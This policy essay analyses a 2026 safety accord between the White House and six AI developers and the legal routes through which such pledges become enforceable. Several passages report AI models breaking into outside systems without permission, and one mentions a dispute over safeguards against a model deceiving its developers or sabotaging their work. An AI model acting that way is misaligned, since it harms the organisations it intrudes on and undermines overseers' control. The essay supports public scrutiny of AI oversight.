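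Some accounts call the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* uses this name for a four-point plan that the same six companies signed after the same meeting, and its description matches the accord's terms. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also uses the name. The two names almost certainly refer to one set of promises.

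The accord has four layers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
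3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The government did not announce any way to enforce these commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing.

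The accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments, because an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor or set up a board committee. But like Responsible Care, it is mostly about procedure. It calls for companies to have controls and check them, but sets no maximum level of risk. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish it, so the public may never learn what the auditor found.

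It also repeats some of what companies were already doing. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety committee since 2024, so OpenAI needs to change little to meet the fourth layer. The outside audit probably requires the biggest change from most signatories. Developers have let outsiders test their models for years, but an audit of the controls would examine whether staff follow the company's rules, which model tests can't show.

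That difference matters because some recent failures seem to have occurred inside the companies. According to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Mascellino adds that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta had also disclosed an incident during testing. An auditor with access to internal messages might have noticed the ignored warnings, which a test of the finished model would not have revealed.

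The White House has since added dates. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. (The report names SpaceX as the sixth company, because it now owns xAI.)

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they know the standards. The auditors could begin by checking whether each company follows its own rules, but a company with weak rules would pass that test more easily than one with strict rules. It will also matter who writes the minimum standards and whether the public can read them. If the standards are as vague as the accord, auditors paid by the companies they judge will have to decide what counts as adequate.

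Research on other industries gives reasons for both hope and doubt. Tuck School of Business associates independent checks, among other features, with successful programmes, and Responsible Care had none in its early years. But the companies signed after what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and the Clean Air Act study found that promises made under threat are less reliable. The companies faced a vaguer threat than a regulator's penalty, so the comparison is loose.

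### How a pledge acquires legal force

A company can't be sued simply for breaking the accord, but its promises can have consequences under other laws. This can happen in at least three ways in the United States and Europe.

| Route | What the law requires | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US deception law | The company's statements to consumers must not mislead them | Federal Trade Commission |
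| California's SB 53 | A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it | California's attorney general |
| EU code of practice | Developers must meet the AI Act's duties, and following the code is one way to show it | European Commission |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. If a company falsely tells customers that it tests every model for a certain danger, that statement can be illegal even if no law requires the test.

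The FTC has long used this power against companies that break their own privacy policies. In 2012 it finalised an order against Facebook, which it had accused of deceiving users about their privacy. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The large penalty came only after the original promises had led to a binding order.

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The commission has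 not accused either company of breaking a pledge, and it may be interested in other matters, but records of safeguards would let it compare a company's promises with its conduct.

Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out of his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. But the FTC had begun its investigation that summer.

Deception law works best against specific statements about the present, such as "we test every model before release", because a statement like "we aim to develop AI responsibly" can hardly be false. A cautious company may therefore promise less. The commission's power also depends on consumers being misled, and few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer protects model weights.

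California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. For companies that had published frameworks under the Seoul commitments, the law made a voluntary promise enforceable by the state's attorney general.

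In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as high risk for hacking, and the group argued that this rating required extra protection against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the protection was needed only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

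SB 53 turned what a year earlier would have been a dispute about a company's reputation into one about a possible violation of state law, even though OpenAI had written the text at issue itself. The law's main weakness is that developers write the frameworks they are held to, so a developer that fears a penalty can revise its framework to require less, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason. The maximum fine is also small for a company that, according to Basu, was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The law probably influences such companies more by making their conduct visible to officials and the press.

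In the EU, legal duties came before the voluntary code. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The voluntary code of practice of July 2025 explains how, and includes a safety framework much like the ones promised in Seoul. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses has to show it in some other way. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

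Both companies still have to obey the Act, and the code is a voluntary way to comply with it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer therefore can't avoid the basic duty by weakening its own framework, as it might in California.

### Do pledges delay laws or prepare them?

Critics argue that voluntary commitments make laws seem unnecessary. Some experimental evidence for this comes from another field. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) describes a survey in which researchers asked people whether they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary pledge and asked again. The pledge varied in whether companies promised 70% or 30% recycled content, and in whether all companies or only half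 took part.

The researchers concluded that companies can use self-regulation to head off stricter rules, and that the number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they promised. A shallow pledge that every company signs may therefore reduce demand for a law more than a strict pledge that only some sign. The accord contains few obligations, and nearly all the leading American developers support it. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". But nobody has run this experiment on AI, and legislators often ignore what voters want.

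The accord is also probably not the reason the United States has no federal AI law. Trump opposed new legislation before the companies signed, and Congress was already deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed the deadlock on the difficulty of reaching a consensus and the speed of the technology, according to Duball. In May 2026, Trump postponed signing an order on voluntary government reviews because he feared such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reports. The order he signed in June was weaker than an earlier draft, which had a much longer review period, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Since Trump was reluctant to ask even for voluntary reviews, he probably would not have supported a binding law if the companies had refused to sign the accord.

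The 2023 commitments are better evidence for the critics. They were meant to be temporary, as the companies said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, but more than three years later no federal law has replaced them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made some reporting compulsory, but his successor rescinded it. The voluntary commitments have outlasted that order because nobody has formally withdrawn them, perhaps because they required so little that there was no need to.

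Others see pledges as a way for governments and companies to try out rules before they become law. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said much the same. But such remarks don't bind anyone, and companies often support regulation in general while opposing particular bills.

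California and the EU provide stronger evidence, because both built binding rules around safety frameworks that companies had already begun to write. By the time California passed SB 53, legislators could read a dozen of these frameworks and reasonably expect large developers to produce one. Legislators can model binding rules on a voluntary scheme only if they can see what companies have agreed to. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) makes this argument about the unpublished framework for government testing, which the signatories want Congress to have in full while it works on binding rules. A secret scheme can still delay legislation as well as a public one can.

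The companies' example may also have made California's law milder. The bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required outside audits of the largest developers and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. SB 53 instead requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own rules, which is close to what many of them had promised in Seoul. It doesn't require outside audits, though the companies have now promised them in the accord.
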